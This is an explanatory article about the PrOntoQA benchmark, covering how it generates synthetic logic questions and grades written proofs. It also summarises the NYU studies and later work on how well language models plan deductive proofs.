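# PrOntoQA and the NYU studies of deductive reasoning in language models

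## How PrOntoQA builds a question and checks a proof

PrOntoQA (Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering) is a synthetic dataset of true-or-false logic questions for testing language models. A program writes each question and the one correct proof of its answer in English simple enough for another program to translate back into formal logic. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, designed the dataset this way so that they could check each step of a model's written reasoning as well as its final "True" or "False".

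Abulhair Saparov and He He did the work at New York University's Center for Data Science. He He co-leads NYU's ML² group, which studies machine learning for language. Saparov was a postdoctoral researcher at NYU and joined Purdue Computer Science in 2024. They presented the paper at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. Their funders included Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

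### Why a right answer is not enough

A language model can pick up a task from a few solved questions in its prompt, called in-context examples, without any training. An ordinary example gives only a question (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; how many does he have now?) and its answer (11). In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working between the two (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). The model then wrote out its own working, which they called a chain of thought, before it answered the next question. With eight such examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems.

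Wei and colleagues checked some chains of thought by hand. They read 50 in which another Google model, LaMDA, had reached the right answer, and found two that had done so by coincidence. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as a calculator error or one missing step. The answer is therefore an imperfect guide to the reasoning, although in this small sample a right answer seldom came from bad reasoning.

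Saparov and He still had two reasons to distrust right answers. Earlier tests mostly used real-world material, so a model may have seen the relevant facts in training and retrieved the answer from memory. A model could also rely on shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the questions that give the answer away without any reasoning. Label accuracy, the share of questions with the right final "True" or "False", does not reveal either problem. Detecting them requires examining the chains themselves, and thousands of chains are too many to read by hand.

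PrOntoQA tests the written proof, and no such check can establish what computation produced the answer. Wei and colleagues call the chain of thought a window into a model's behaviour, but they leave that question open.

### From an ontology to a question

The generator works in four stages, which Saparov and He illustrate with a cat called Fae.

The program starts by randomly generating an ontology, which is a set of 3 to 10 concepts linked by "every A is a B" relations. A concept can also have a property, such as "warm-blooded" or "not herbivorous". The ontology is linear, meaning that no concept has more than one subtype directly below it, so the concepts form a single chain. In Fae's example, the chain runs from cat up through carnivore, mammal and vertebrate to animal.

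The proof comes next. The program picks a starting concept at random, declares that some named individual belongs to it ("Fae is a cat") and walks up the ladder. Each move is one application of modus ponens:

$$\frac{f(a) \qquad \forall x\,(f(x) \to g(x))}{g(a)}$$

The rule is that if *a* is an *f* and every *f* is a *g*, then *a* is a *g*. For example, "Fae is a carnivore" follows from "Fae is a cat" and "All cats are carnivores". Textbook natural deduction does this in two steps, first applying the general statement to Fae and then drawing the conclusion. Saparov and He treat the two steps as one rule and call it a hop. Their only other rule lets a proof state something given in the question. The walk stops after a set number of hops, either at a concept or at a property. Fae's proof has two hops, from cat to carnivore and from carnivore to "not herbivorous".

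In the third stage, a simple grammar turns the ontology into English sentences, which form the context of the question. Each relation becomes a sentence like "All cats are carnivores" or "Every cat is a carnivore", and each property gets a sentence too.

The program writes the proof's starting fact as "Fae is a cat". It then chooses, with equal probability, whether to ask about the proof's conclusion or its negation. Here it asks whether Fae is not herbivorous, so the label is "True". If it had asked whether Fae is herbivorous, the label would have been "False". Finally, the program writes out the conclusion of every proof step, in order, as the chain of thought. In this example, the steps are that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, Fae is a carnivore, carnivores are not herbivorous, and Fae is not herbivorous. This chain of thought is the gold proof, which the checker later compares with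 the model's attempt.

Even a single chain of categories leaves choices in a proof. In this ontology, every carnivore is a mammal and is not herbivorous, so two valid steps follow from "Fae is a carnivore", and only one leads to the goal. The main finding of the 2022 study, that models often took the step that didn't lead to the goal, depends on these choices.

Saparov and He varied three features of the questions:

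- **Length.** Proofs have 1, 3 or 5 hops.
- **Sentence order.** The context can run up the ladder, as Fae's does, so that the sentences arrive in the order in which the proof needs them. It can also run down, which reverses that order and may make the task harder.
- **Vocabulary.** By default the concepts have invented names like "wumpus", about which a model can have learned nothing useful. "True" ontologies use real names and agree with the real world; the program draws them from three that Saparov and He wrote by hand. "False" ontologies put real names on a random ladder, which tends to produce statements like "All mammals are cats".

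The vocabulary setting helps researchers check whether a model is relying on memory. If the model does better on true ontologies than on fictional ones of the same length, background knowledge is probably helping it.

The generator is public in the *PrOntoQA-OOD* repository, with command-line options for hop count, order and ontology type. A five-hop proof is short by later standards. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) groups PrOntoQA with older benchmarks whose depths "remain shallow". For *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), Huang, Nickell and colleagues extended the dataset to test greater depths.

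### The shortcut and the distractor

If questions are built exactly as above, a model can answer them without reasoning. The context mentions the property in the question only once, so a model can find the word "herbivorous", look for a "not" in front of it, and compare that with the question, ignoring the statements about cats and carnivores. When Saparov and He tried such questions on InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback, the model predicted the labels almost perfectly.

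To fix this, the program adds one extra sentence, called a distractor, at a random place in the context. The sentence introduces a concept unconnected to the ladder and gives it the opposite of the property in question. For example, the context for a fictional question about whether Alex is hot contains "Every dumpus is not hot", which the proof needs, and "Every yumpus is hot", although yumpuses appear nowhere else. Searching for "hot" now turns up both answers. For the question about Fae, the distractor could be "Every insect is herbivorous".

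The distractor closes one shortcut and does little else. Nothing leads from Alex to the yumpuses, so a model that follows the links upward from Alex never reaches the distractor and has no extra choice to make. The 2023 follow-up added distractors at every hop.

### How the checker reads a proof

To grade a model's chain of thought, the checker first translates it into logic, using the grammar that produced the questions. "Fae is a cat" becomes cat(fae), and "Cats are carnivores" becomes ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)). The checker does the same for the context and the gold proof. It marks any sentence it cannot parse as incorrect.

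The checker then goes through the model's sentences in order and tries to derive each one from the context and from what the model has already established. For a statement about an individual, it searches backwards. To derive "Fae is a carnivore", it finds a general statement that ends in "carnivore", such as "Every cat is a carnivore", and then tries to derive "Fae is a cat" in the same way. For a general statement such as "Cats are mammals", it looks for a chain of relations in the context that connects cats to mammals.

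Saparov and He sort the steps along three dimensions.

*Validity* concerns whether the step follows. A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules that the gold proofs use, broadly valid if it follows only with some further rule of logic, and invalid otherwise. In practice, the checker tests for one further rule, which infers "every *f* is an *h*" from "every *f* is a *g*" and "every *g* is an *h*". Saparov and He found no others in the models' output.

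A proof step is *atomic* if it uses exactly one application of a rule, and non-atomic if it leaves something out. Stating a given sentence counts as applying a rule, so a model that goes from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" without writing "Cats are carnivores" has taken a non-atomic step.

A step's *utility* is misleading if the step starts from the gold proof but its conclusion lies outside it, and "correct" otherwise. Even steps further along a wrong branch count as "correct", because they no longer start from the gold proof. The label is therefore good for locating where a proof went astray, but less useful for measuring how far it strayed.

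A canonical step is strictly valid, atomic and correct, and every step in the gold proof is canonical. The table gives one example about Fae for each kind of step.

| Kind of step | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | "Fae is a carnivore", after "Fae is a cat" and "Cats are carnivores" | One rule application, on the gold proof |
| Strictly valid, atomic, misleading | "Fae is a mammal", after "Fae is a carnivore" and "Every carnivore is a mammal" | Sound, but leads away from the goal |
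| Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct | "Fae is a carnivore", straight after "Fae is a cat" | Leaves out the sentence about cats |
| Strictly valid, non-atomic, misleading | "Fae is a mammal", straight after "Fae is a carnivore" | Leaves out a sentence and leads away from the goal |
| Broadly valid, correct | "Every cat is not herbivorous", and from it "Fae is not herbivorous" | Merges two general statements, on the way to the goal |
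| Broadly valid, misleading | "Every cat is a mammal", and from it "Fae is a mammal" | Merges two general statements, away from the goal |
| Invalid | "Every carnivore is a cat" | Reverses a statement in the context |

### When a proof counts as correct

Proof accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's steps form an unbroken path from the context to the conclusion. How high it comes out depends on which steps may belong to the path, and Saparov and He define four versions:

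- **Strict proof accuracy** admits only canonical steps.
- **"Skip" proof accuracy** also admits strictly valid, correct steps that are non-atomic, so a model may leave out the obvious.
- **Broad proof accuracy** adds broadly valid steps to the canonical ones.
- **Valid proof accuracy** admits every strictly or broadly valid step.

The strict version may mark down a model for leaving out premises, though people rarely state every premise either. All four versions are lenient about steps off the path to the goal, which they ignore. If a model writes "Every carnivore is a cat", never uses it, and then properly derives "Fae is not herbivorous", the proof counts as correct despite the invalid step. A proof that detours to "Fae is a mammal" also counts as correct if the model returns to the path. This leniency is reasonable for testing whether a model can reach the goal by real inference, but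 a logic teacher would apply a stricter standard.

### ProofWriter and FOLIO

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), from the Allen Institute for AI, inspired PrOntoQA and is its closest relative. It also uses templated English facts and rules with proofs attached, up to a depth of five. Many of its questions have several proofs, and a few have more than 3,000, so it is hard to say whether a given step departs from the correct proof. *ProofWriter* scores a proof as right only if it exactly matches one of the gold proofs. PrOntoQA has a single gold proof per question, which allows a finer diagnosis of errors. *ProofWriter* also has no option to switch between true, false and fictional ontologies, and Saparov and He did not have access to its generator.

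For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had people write the questions instead. The dataset has 1,430 conclusions to judge against 487 sets of premises, each with a translation into first-order logic that an inference engine verified. Its language is far more natural than PrOntoQA's and its logic is richer, with "or", "and" and "not" in many combinations. Han and colleagues correctly point out that PrOntoQA needs only repeated modus ponens, but that simplicity makes it possible to parse every step. FOLIO has no proofs that a program can easily read, so its users score the label ("True", "False" or "Unknown") and learn little about how a model arrived at it.

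*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) later extended step checking to questions like FOLIO's by training models to write each step in a structured form that names its premises and its rule. A logic solver then tests whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, later steps may rely on the conclusion. The system also traces the final answer back through the steps that support it, and during training only those steps earn credit for a right answer. PrOntoQA's checker doesn't require the model to be trained this way, because the eight solved questions in each prompt show an off-the-shelf model which kind of sentence to write.

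## The 2022 study: valid steps but poor proof planning

Saparov and He first ran PrOntoQA on models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family over three days in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The strongest model usually wrote valid steps, even about invented concepts. But when several valid steps were available, it often took one that led away from the goal and then failed to return to the right path. Saparov and He describe this as a difficulty with proof planning.

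### Six models, 48 experiments

The six models were the original GPT-3 (davinci), three smaller models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and two later versions of davinci, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means text-davinci-002.

Each prompt contained eight solved questions with their gold proofs, followed by one unsolved question for which the model had to write the chain of thought and the label. All nine questions came from the same settings, so a five-hop test question followed eight five-hop examples.

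Each experiment consisted of 400 such prompts. Saparov and He tested text-davinci-002 on all 18 combinations of ontology type, proof length and sentence order. They ran the remaining 30 experiments on the other five models, all in top-down order, where the context starts at the top of the ladder and so runs in the reverse order of the proof.

Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance, so Saparov and He's main results concern this one model. They measure it by valid proof accuracy, the most permissive of their four standards. They could not explain why it did so much better than text-davinci-001, though they note that it accepts about twice as much text.

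The model did well on proofs of one and three hops. At five hops, the order of the sentences made a large difference. With fictional concepts and top-down order, the model's valid proof accuracy was 54.5%, which the paper describes as chance. That comparison slightly understates the model's performance, because guessing labels at random would get half of them right without producing any proofs.

False ontologies gave slightly lower scores than fictional ones. True ontologies gave much higher scores, which did not drop between three and five hops. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, which lets the model skip steps. They warn that a model that relies on this knowledge may do worse in unfamiliar situations.

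Another possible explanation is that the model copied parts of its proof from the prompt. There were only three true ontologies, so if the program picks one at random for each question, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the eight solved questions used the same ladder as the test question. This kind of copying isn't possible with fictional questions, because the program builds a new ladder for each one.

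### The first wrong step

For five-hop fictional questions, Saparov and He report that 93.2% of the model's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These shares add up to 101.5%, which is too much for rounding to explain, so at least one must be wrong. The error is too small to change the overall result that more than nine in ten steps were strictly valid.

Even so, these shares don't rule out invalid steps as the main cause of failure. A five-hop gold proof has 11 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 5.9% chance of being invalid, about half of proofs of that length would contain an invalid step, which is close to the actual failure rate in the hardest fictional setting.

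Saparov and He identified the first non-canonical step in each incorrect proof, meaning the first step that was not a single valid move along the gold proof. For text-davinci-002, this was usually a misleading step, which is valid but leads away from the goal, and far less often an invalid one. In smaller models, the first non-canonical step was more often invalid or skipped part of the proof. Both of these errors became rarer as models grew, which left misleading steps as the main source of error.

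Many proofs with a misleading step still counted as correct, because the model later returned to the correct path and the checker ignores detours. Proofs failed when the model did not return, and the longer it stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return.

### How the model lost Alex

The fictional question about whether Alex is hot shows both parts. Its concepts form this ladder, in which every arrow means "every A is a B":

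jompus → rompus → zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → vumpus → numpus

Alex is a zumpus, and no dumpus is hot. The correct proof takes four hops to show that Alex is a dumpus and a fifth to conclude that Alex is not hot. The correct label is "False".

The model made the first four hops without a mistake. After "Alex is a dumpus", it could validly conclude either that Alex is not hot or that Alex is a vumpus. It chose vumpus and then moved to numpus, the top of the chain. It then wrote "Numpuses are jompuses", which appears nowhere in the context and puts Alex at the bottom of the chain. From there it moved back up to zumpus, where Alex had started, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered "True" without ever mentioning whether anything is hot.

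The invalid step is the most obvious error here, but the proof had already gone wrong two hops earlier, when the model moved past "dumpus," the concept whose property the question asked about. The model could easily have recovered by adding that every dumpus is not hot, since "Alex is a dumpus" was still in the text.

In a linear ontology, the model goes wrong mainly by climbing past the concept whose property it needs. Each concept has at most one concept directly above it and at most one property, so the proof has at most two possible next steps at any point. If the model states a property too early, such as "Alex is small", nothing follows from it and the model can resume climbing.

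Avoiding that mistake takes hardly any search. At each step, the model only has to check whether the concept's property is the one in the question. It could also have counted hops, since all eight examples stopped after the same number. The 2022 version of PrOntoQA is therefore a mild test of search. Failure is informative, but success is little evidence that a model can solve problems where the right branch looks no different from the wrong one until many steps later. Saparov and He point out that mathematical proofs offer far more choices at each step.

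The model's choices were still much better than random. The proof about Alex has five points with two possible next steps. Choosing at random at each point, without backtracking, would complete the proof in an average of 1 in 32 attempts.

### Greedy reasoning and greedy decoding

The paper's title calls language models "greedy reasoners". In computer science, a greedy method takes whatever looks best at the moment and does not reconsider. Huang and colleagues sum up the 2022 finding by saying that models "reason greedily at branch points".

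Greedy decoding is different from greedy reasoning. Under greedy decoding, the software always outputs the next token (a word or piece of a word) to which the language model assigns the highest probability. Saparov and He used this setting in their main experiments, so it may have caused the greedy reasoning. For example, a model that gave the right step a probability of 45% and the wrong one 55% would take the wrong one every time.

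They tested this with self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of thought and combines them. They drew 40 chains for each question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and scored each chain *s* by the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{j=1}^{|s|}\log p(s_j \mid s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})\right)$$

Here |*s*| is the number of tokens in the chain and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*-th token. They then translated the chains into logic, added up the scores of chains that expressed the same proof, and chose the proof with the highest total. On 100 five-hop fictional questions in top-down order, valid proof accuracy was 56%, compared with 54.5% with greedy decoding.

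The printed samples suggest why the gain was so small. One question asks whether Polly is angry, and the correct proof ends at "Each yumpus is angry". A sampled chain with that proof has an average token probability of about 0.954. Another chain continues past yumpus, includes the made-up rule "Rompuses are not angry" and answers "False", with an average of about 0.978. The wrong chain is longer, and averaging can favor a long run of predictable sentences, but by a rough count its total probability is also higher. Saparov and He saw the same preference in other questions that the model got wrong. They conclude that searching for more probable proofs, with methods such as beam search, will not fix the planning problem.

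Their other attempted remedy was to show the model how to recover from wrong turns. The solved examples in the prompt normally contain only the shortest proof. For this test, the examples instead followed a depth-first search, which pursues one branch and, if it fails, goes back to try another. Valid proof accuracy in the same setting was 55%, again on 100 questions.

Neither result differs significantly from the baseline, but the tests were small. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a gain of five or even eight points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiments make a large improvement unlikely for this model and these prompts, but they did not test models trained to search and backtrack.

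### Were the labels good enough after all?

Saparov and He built PrOntoQA because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They compared label accuracy with proof accuracy under four standards across all 48 experiments. Label accuracy correlated poorly with proof accuracy under the strict and broad standards, but well under the more permissive ones, and best with valid proof accuracy. They conclude that label accuracy is still a suitable measure of reasoning, and that valid proof accuracy is the most suitable of the four standards.

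The argument is somewhat circular, since each measure is validated by its agreement with the other. The agreement also depends on how the questions are built. Without the distractor sentence, a model could find the label by matching words, and label accuracy would not measure reasoning. The distractor may also lead a model that gets lost in the proof to the wrong label. In the Polly example, the context contains the distractor "Dumpuses are not angry", and the lost model ended up attaching "not angry" to a different concept. If this is common, label accuracy tends to fall along with proof accuracy. If lost models guessed instead, they would be right half the time, and label accuracy would be well above proof accuracy.

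*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4 answered PrOntoQA questions without being told to reason. It got 83% of the labels right, but only 1% of those right answers included all the necessary steps, because the model usually wrote just "True" or "False". Label accuracy can rank models on this dataset, but finding the wrong turn in the Alex proof required reading the steps.

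### PrOntoQA in 2026

The 2022 scores no longer reflect what leading models can do. McGinness and Baumgartner tested nine leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on 300 questions with false ontologies. The newest group consisted of large reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Two of them, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to a perfect score, and nearly all their correct answers included every necessary step. A separate check found no sign that the questions were in either model's training data.

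These proofs had at most three hops, a length that text-davinci-002 already handled well in 2022, so the scores are weaker evidence about planning than they might seem. PrOntoQA's checker relies on the original grammar and can miss steps that models write in their own style. McGinness and Baumgartner instead wrote 118 text patterns to recognise the steps and read 835 responses by hand.

Papers from 2026 still report PrOntoQA scores, but often for older or smaller models. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists 91% for GPT-4 and 99% for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompts. It reports 100% for its own method, in which GPT-4o translates the question into a program and a logic solver works out the answer. It tests newer models, including GPT-5.2, only on harder questions from the Law School Admission Test. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (Fang, Thai and Lei, 2026) tests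 small open models on five-hop questions, and their scores vary widely.

| Model | Test | Label accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1–3 hops, no instruction to reason | 47% | McGinness and Baumgartner |
| GPT-4 | 1–3 hops, no instruction to reason | 83% | McGinness and Baumgartner |
| GPT-4o | 1–3 hops, no instruction to reason | 93.3% | McGinness and Baumgartner |
| o3 | 1–3 hops, no instruction to reason | 96.7% | McGinness and Baumgartner |
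| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1–3 hops, no instruction to reason | 98.7% | McGinness and Baumgartner |
| GPT-4 | Chain-of-thought prompt | 91% | Ni and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Chain-of-thought prompt | 99% | Ni and colleagues |
| Llama-2-13B | 5 hops, chain-of-thought prompt | 48.6% | Fang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 hops, chain-of-thought prompt | 70.6% | Fang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 hops, chain-of-thought prompt | 87.2% | Fang and colleagues |
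| Gemma-2-9B | 5 hops, chain-of-thought prompt | 87.4% | Fang and colleagues |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, compare 33 reasoning datasets and rate PrOntoQA's saturation as "High". They list it as one of only seven whose scoring includes a programmatic check of the model's reasoning. They distinguish two kinds of saturation. A benchmark reaches its ceiling when the best two or three models score around 95% or more, and it becomes obsolete when most models score above 90% and its scores no longer separate them. PrOntoQA has reached its ceiling, but at five hops it still separates small models.

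Longer proofs restore some of the difficulty. On the extended version of PrOntoQA by Huang and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored between 52% and 57% after various kinds of training on proof steps, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Much stronger models also struggle with long deductions on other tests. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* tested eight reasoning models on yes-or-no problems of increasing depth, and the accuracy of most fell sharply after depth 10. GPT-5.5 maintained high accuracy the longest, up to depth 16, while Claude Opus 4.7 was close to chance by depth 22.

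## The 2023 study: unfamiliar rules and larger proofs

In the 2022 experiments, the solved examples in each prompt matched the test question in length and kind, and every gold proof used only modus ponens, so a model could do well by imitating the examples. But deductive proofs can grow without limit, through added steps or proofs nested inside other proofs. No set of examples can cover them all, so a general reasoner has to handle proofs more complex than any it has seen.

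In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (2023), Saparov, Pang and colleagues at New York University, Google and Boston University tested four models for this ability and built an extended dataset called PrOntoQA-OOD. "OOD" here stands for "out-of-demonstration", not the usual machine learning term "out of distribution". It means that the test question comes from a different distribution than the in-context examples.

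### Six rules of deduction

The extended dataset adds five rules to modus ponens. All six come from natural deduction, a standard system of formal proof.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens (implication elimination) | Fae is a cat. All cats are carnivores. So Fae is a carnivore. |
| Conjunction introduction | Fae is small. Fae is loud. So Fae is small and loud. |
| Conjunction elimination | Fae is small and loud. So Fae is loud. |
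| Disjunction introduction | Fae is small. So Fae is small or striped. |
| Proof by cases (disjunction elimination) | Fae is a cat or a dog. Suppose Fae is a cat; then Fae is a mammal. Suppose Fae is a dog; then Fae is a mammal. So Fae is a mammal. |
| Proof by contradiction | Fae is not a mammal. All dogs are mammals. Suppose Fae is a dog; then Fae is a mammal, which contradicts the first statement. So Fae is not a dog. |

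Proof by cases and proof by contradiction are harder to write because they contain hypothetical subproofs, which begin by assuming something that may be false. Conclusions that follow from the assumption hold only inside the subproof, so the writer has to keep track of what is established and what is only assumed.

The questions use only invented concept names. Instead of answering "True" or "False", the model has to write the whole proof for a goal such as "Prove: Max is a gorpus".

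### Building larger proofs

Saparov and colleagues treat a proof as a tree, with the conclusion at one end and the given facts at the other. The generator controls the proof's depth, which is the length of the chain of steps, and its width, which is the number of premises each step needs. A step that derives "Fae is small, loud and kind" from three separate facts, for example, has a width of three.

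Compositional proofs mix several rules. The generator builds them backwards by picking a rule at random for the final step, choosing the premises that the rule needs, and generating a proof of each premise in the same way. One example proves that Alex is a mammal and not mean, using conjunction introduction as the last step to join the two halves. The first half follows from "Alex is a dog" by modus ponens. The second half is proved by contradiction, since supposing that Alex is mean conflicts with the premises that Alex is blue and that mean things are not blue.

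The new dataset also has distractors at every hop. If a proof needs "All cats are feline", the context may also contain "All cats are graceful". Both statements apply to any cat, but only the first leads to the goal. For proof by cases, the generator adds a second "or" statement, so the model must choose which one to split into cases.

### A stricter check

The new checker works much like the original one, but it also requires each derived statement to come immediately after one of its premises.

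To see why, suppose the context states that carnivores are not herbivorous. A model correctly derives "Fae is a carnivore", moves on to "Fae is a mammal", invents the rule that no mammal is herbivorous, and concludes that Fae is not herbivorous. The conclusion follows from the context through the statement about carnivores, so a check of validity alone would accept the proof even though the model relied on a rule it made up. The proof fails the new requirement because the sentence just before the conclusion is the invented rule.

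In other ways, the checker is lenient. It ignores the order of items joined by "and" or "or", and it accepts two rules beyond the six. One lets a proof merge general statements, which the original checker also allowed. The other is modus tollens, which goes directly from "All dogs are mammals" and "Fae is not a mammal" to "Fae is not a dog".

### The experiments

The study tested four models, which were GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003), Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion, and Google's FLAN-T5 with 11 billion. Prompts usually contained eight solved examples, but those in the tests of depth and width contained four. Each experiment on a single rule had 100 trials.

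For each kind of question, Saparov and colleagues compared proof accuracy when the examples matched the test question and when they differed from it. They published the results as charts without exact figures, so their findings are comparisons between conditions.

### Rules missing from the examples

Most models applied each rule reasonably well when the examples in the prompt used the same rule. GPT-3.5 did best, and LLaMA performed about as well as the much larger PaLM. FLAN-T5 could use modus ponens and conjunction elimination but did not learn the other rules.

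Next, the researchers removed the tested rule from the examples, so that each example showed one of the other five rules instead. The models could still use both conjunction rules, disjunction introduction and, to some extent, modus ponens, but none could use proof by cases.

GPT-3.5's attempt to prove "Max is a gorpus" illustrates the failure. The context states that Max is a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and that all three are gorpuses. The correct proof supposes each possibility in turn and derives "Max is a gorpus" from each. GPT-3.5 copied the "or" statement and then stated "Max is a tumpus" as a fact. It next wrote "Max is a wumpus", then cited "Rompuses are gorpuses" and concluded that Max is a gorpus, although it had never shown that Max is a rompus. The model chose the right "or" statement over the distractor and reached a true conclusion, but without supposing any of the three possibilities.

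The results for proof by contradiction are harder to interpret. Saparov and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 solved these questions without a demonstration by using modus tollens, but a few sentences later they write that no model could use proof by contradiction without one. The two statements are compatible if the first is about reaching the conclusion and the second about the method. Suppose everything that is a wumpus or a rompus is a lempus, and Max is not a lempus. Modus tollens shows in one step that Max is neither a wumpus nor a rompus, and the checker accepts this step. GPT-3.5's success is therefore weak evidence that it could reason from a supposition.

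Proof by cases has no equivalent shortcut, which makes it the better test of hypothetical subproofs. The researchers suggest this as a reason GPT-3.5 did worse on it. They conclude from the failures on both rules that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was not enough to teach these models to write such subproofs unprompted.

### Hypothetical subproofs in later models

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, used PrOntoQA-OOD to study how large a model must be to apply each rule after seeing it demonstrated. They tested 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 100 questions per rule. Most prompts had eight examples, but the GPT-2 models got three because they could not process longer prompts.

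All the models scored above 95% on the simplest rules, such as conjunction introduction. On proof by cases, GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) scored 0% and OpenELM-1.1B-Instruct scored 53%. On proof by contradiction, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) scored 0% and StableLM 2 Zephyr (1.6 billion) scored 22%. Hsiao and Dutta infer that reasoning improves sharply above about 1.6 billion parameters.

Hsiao and Dutta's own data cast doubt on a sharp threshold. Before any extra training, OpenELM-270M scored 41% on proof by cases, although it is about a third the size of GPT-2 Large. The models on either side of each gap also come from different families, and the GPT-2 models saw fewer examples. The data show more clearly that hypothetical subproofs are difficult. When Hsiao and Dutta fine-tuned six of the smallest models on examples of all six rules, every model scored above 90% on the four simpler rules.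 On proof by cases, OpenELM-270M rose to 66%, but SmolLM2-135M fell from 19% to 0%.

Recent frontier models can write these subproofs. In May 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou published results for 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which a program checks formal proofs. One task has 400 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "if" and "not". The models wrote their proofs in a small formal language, which the prompt explained with several examples. Typical proofs involve suppositions, cases and contradictions, and half of the shortest correct proofs found had 19 lines or more.

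The researchers graded each proof twice, first with a strict checker that rejected any proof with an error. A more tolerant checker repaired slips such as a missing semicolon or a confusion between the left and right halves of an "and" statement, but still rejected steps that did not follow. In a separate task, models read 300 proofs, half of them faulty, and had to identify the first error in each faulty one.

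| Model | Writing proofs, strict | Writing proofs, tolerant | Checking proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 23% |

The prompt described every rule, so this was not a repeat of the 2023 test. The scores do show that the best models can now plan and carry out proofs with hypothetical subproofs, at least on problems of this size. ProofGrid also includes harder tasks that no model solves.

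The mistake GPT-3.5 made about Max has not disappeared entirely. In one problem, GPT-5 had to derive A and argued by cases from "not C, or A". Unlike GPT-3.5, it set up the cases correctly, but in the first case it supposed "not C" and then claimed A, which did not follow.

### Proofs that combine rules

The models in the 2023 study were better at combining rules than at using new ones. To test combination, Saparov and colleagues gave the models in-context examples that each showed a single rule, then asked a question whose proof required several of those rules. They tested each of the four models at four levels of complexity. In 13 of these 16 experiments, the model was about as accurate as it was when the examples themselves combined rules.

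This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that language models struggle to combine familiar parts in new ways. They suggest that much of that work was about translating sentences into formal representations, which may be a different skill.

A small gap between the two conditions does not always mean success, because a model that fails in both also shows no gap. Saparov and colleagues give this warning about FLAN-T5 on single rules, but it also applies to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trouble once a proof needed four kinds of rule. In one such question, GPT-3.5 had to prove that Polly is not a lempus. The correct proof supposes that Polly is a lempus and derives a contradiction. GPT-3.5 again avoided a hypothetical subproof, this time by changing "is not a lorpus" to "is not a lempus" in a rule from the context, which let it reach the conclusion in one step.

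### Deeper and wider proofs

In the tests of proof size, the examples had a depth or width of two, and the test questions went up to five. Accuracy fell as proofs got deeper. Saparov and colleagues describe this in the abstract as difficulty generalizing to longer proofs, but in the results section they attribute the drop to harder questions, because accuracy also fell when the examples were as deep as the test questions.

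The results section better describes what the experiment measured. The models did worse on longer proofs, but mostly not because the examples were short. The researchers name one exception, GPT-3.5 on conjunction elimination, where accuracy stayed high when the examples were as long as the test proofs and fell when they were shorter. This is puzzling because their depth charts cover only modus ponens and conjunction introduction.

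Results for width depended on the rule. Models did fairly well on wider conjunction elimination, perhaps because ordinary text contains many long lists, but only GPT-3.5 succeeded at wider conjunction introduction.

Tests with a maximum of five don't show how models handle much larger proofs. Huang and colleagues point out that the original generator can't make such proofs because it has only 17 concept names. They expanded the vocabulary to 624 names and produced proofs of up to 64 steps. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied depth and width separately from 5 to 20 in 2,880 questions, with up to 20 distractors. It tested six large reasoning models and two other language models. Accuracy fell as either depth or width increased, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest.

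*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, from October 2026, tests models on problems up to depth 22. Each of its 2,400 questions gives a set of facts and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and asks whether a statement is provable. Half of the statements are. At depth 20, GPT-5.5, the best of the eight reasoning models, was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in about half a second.

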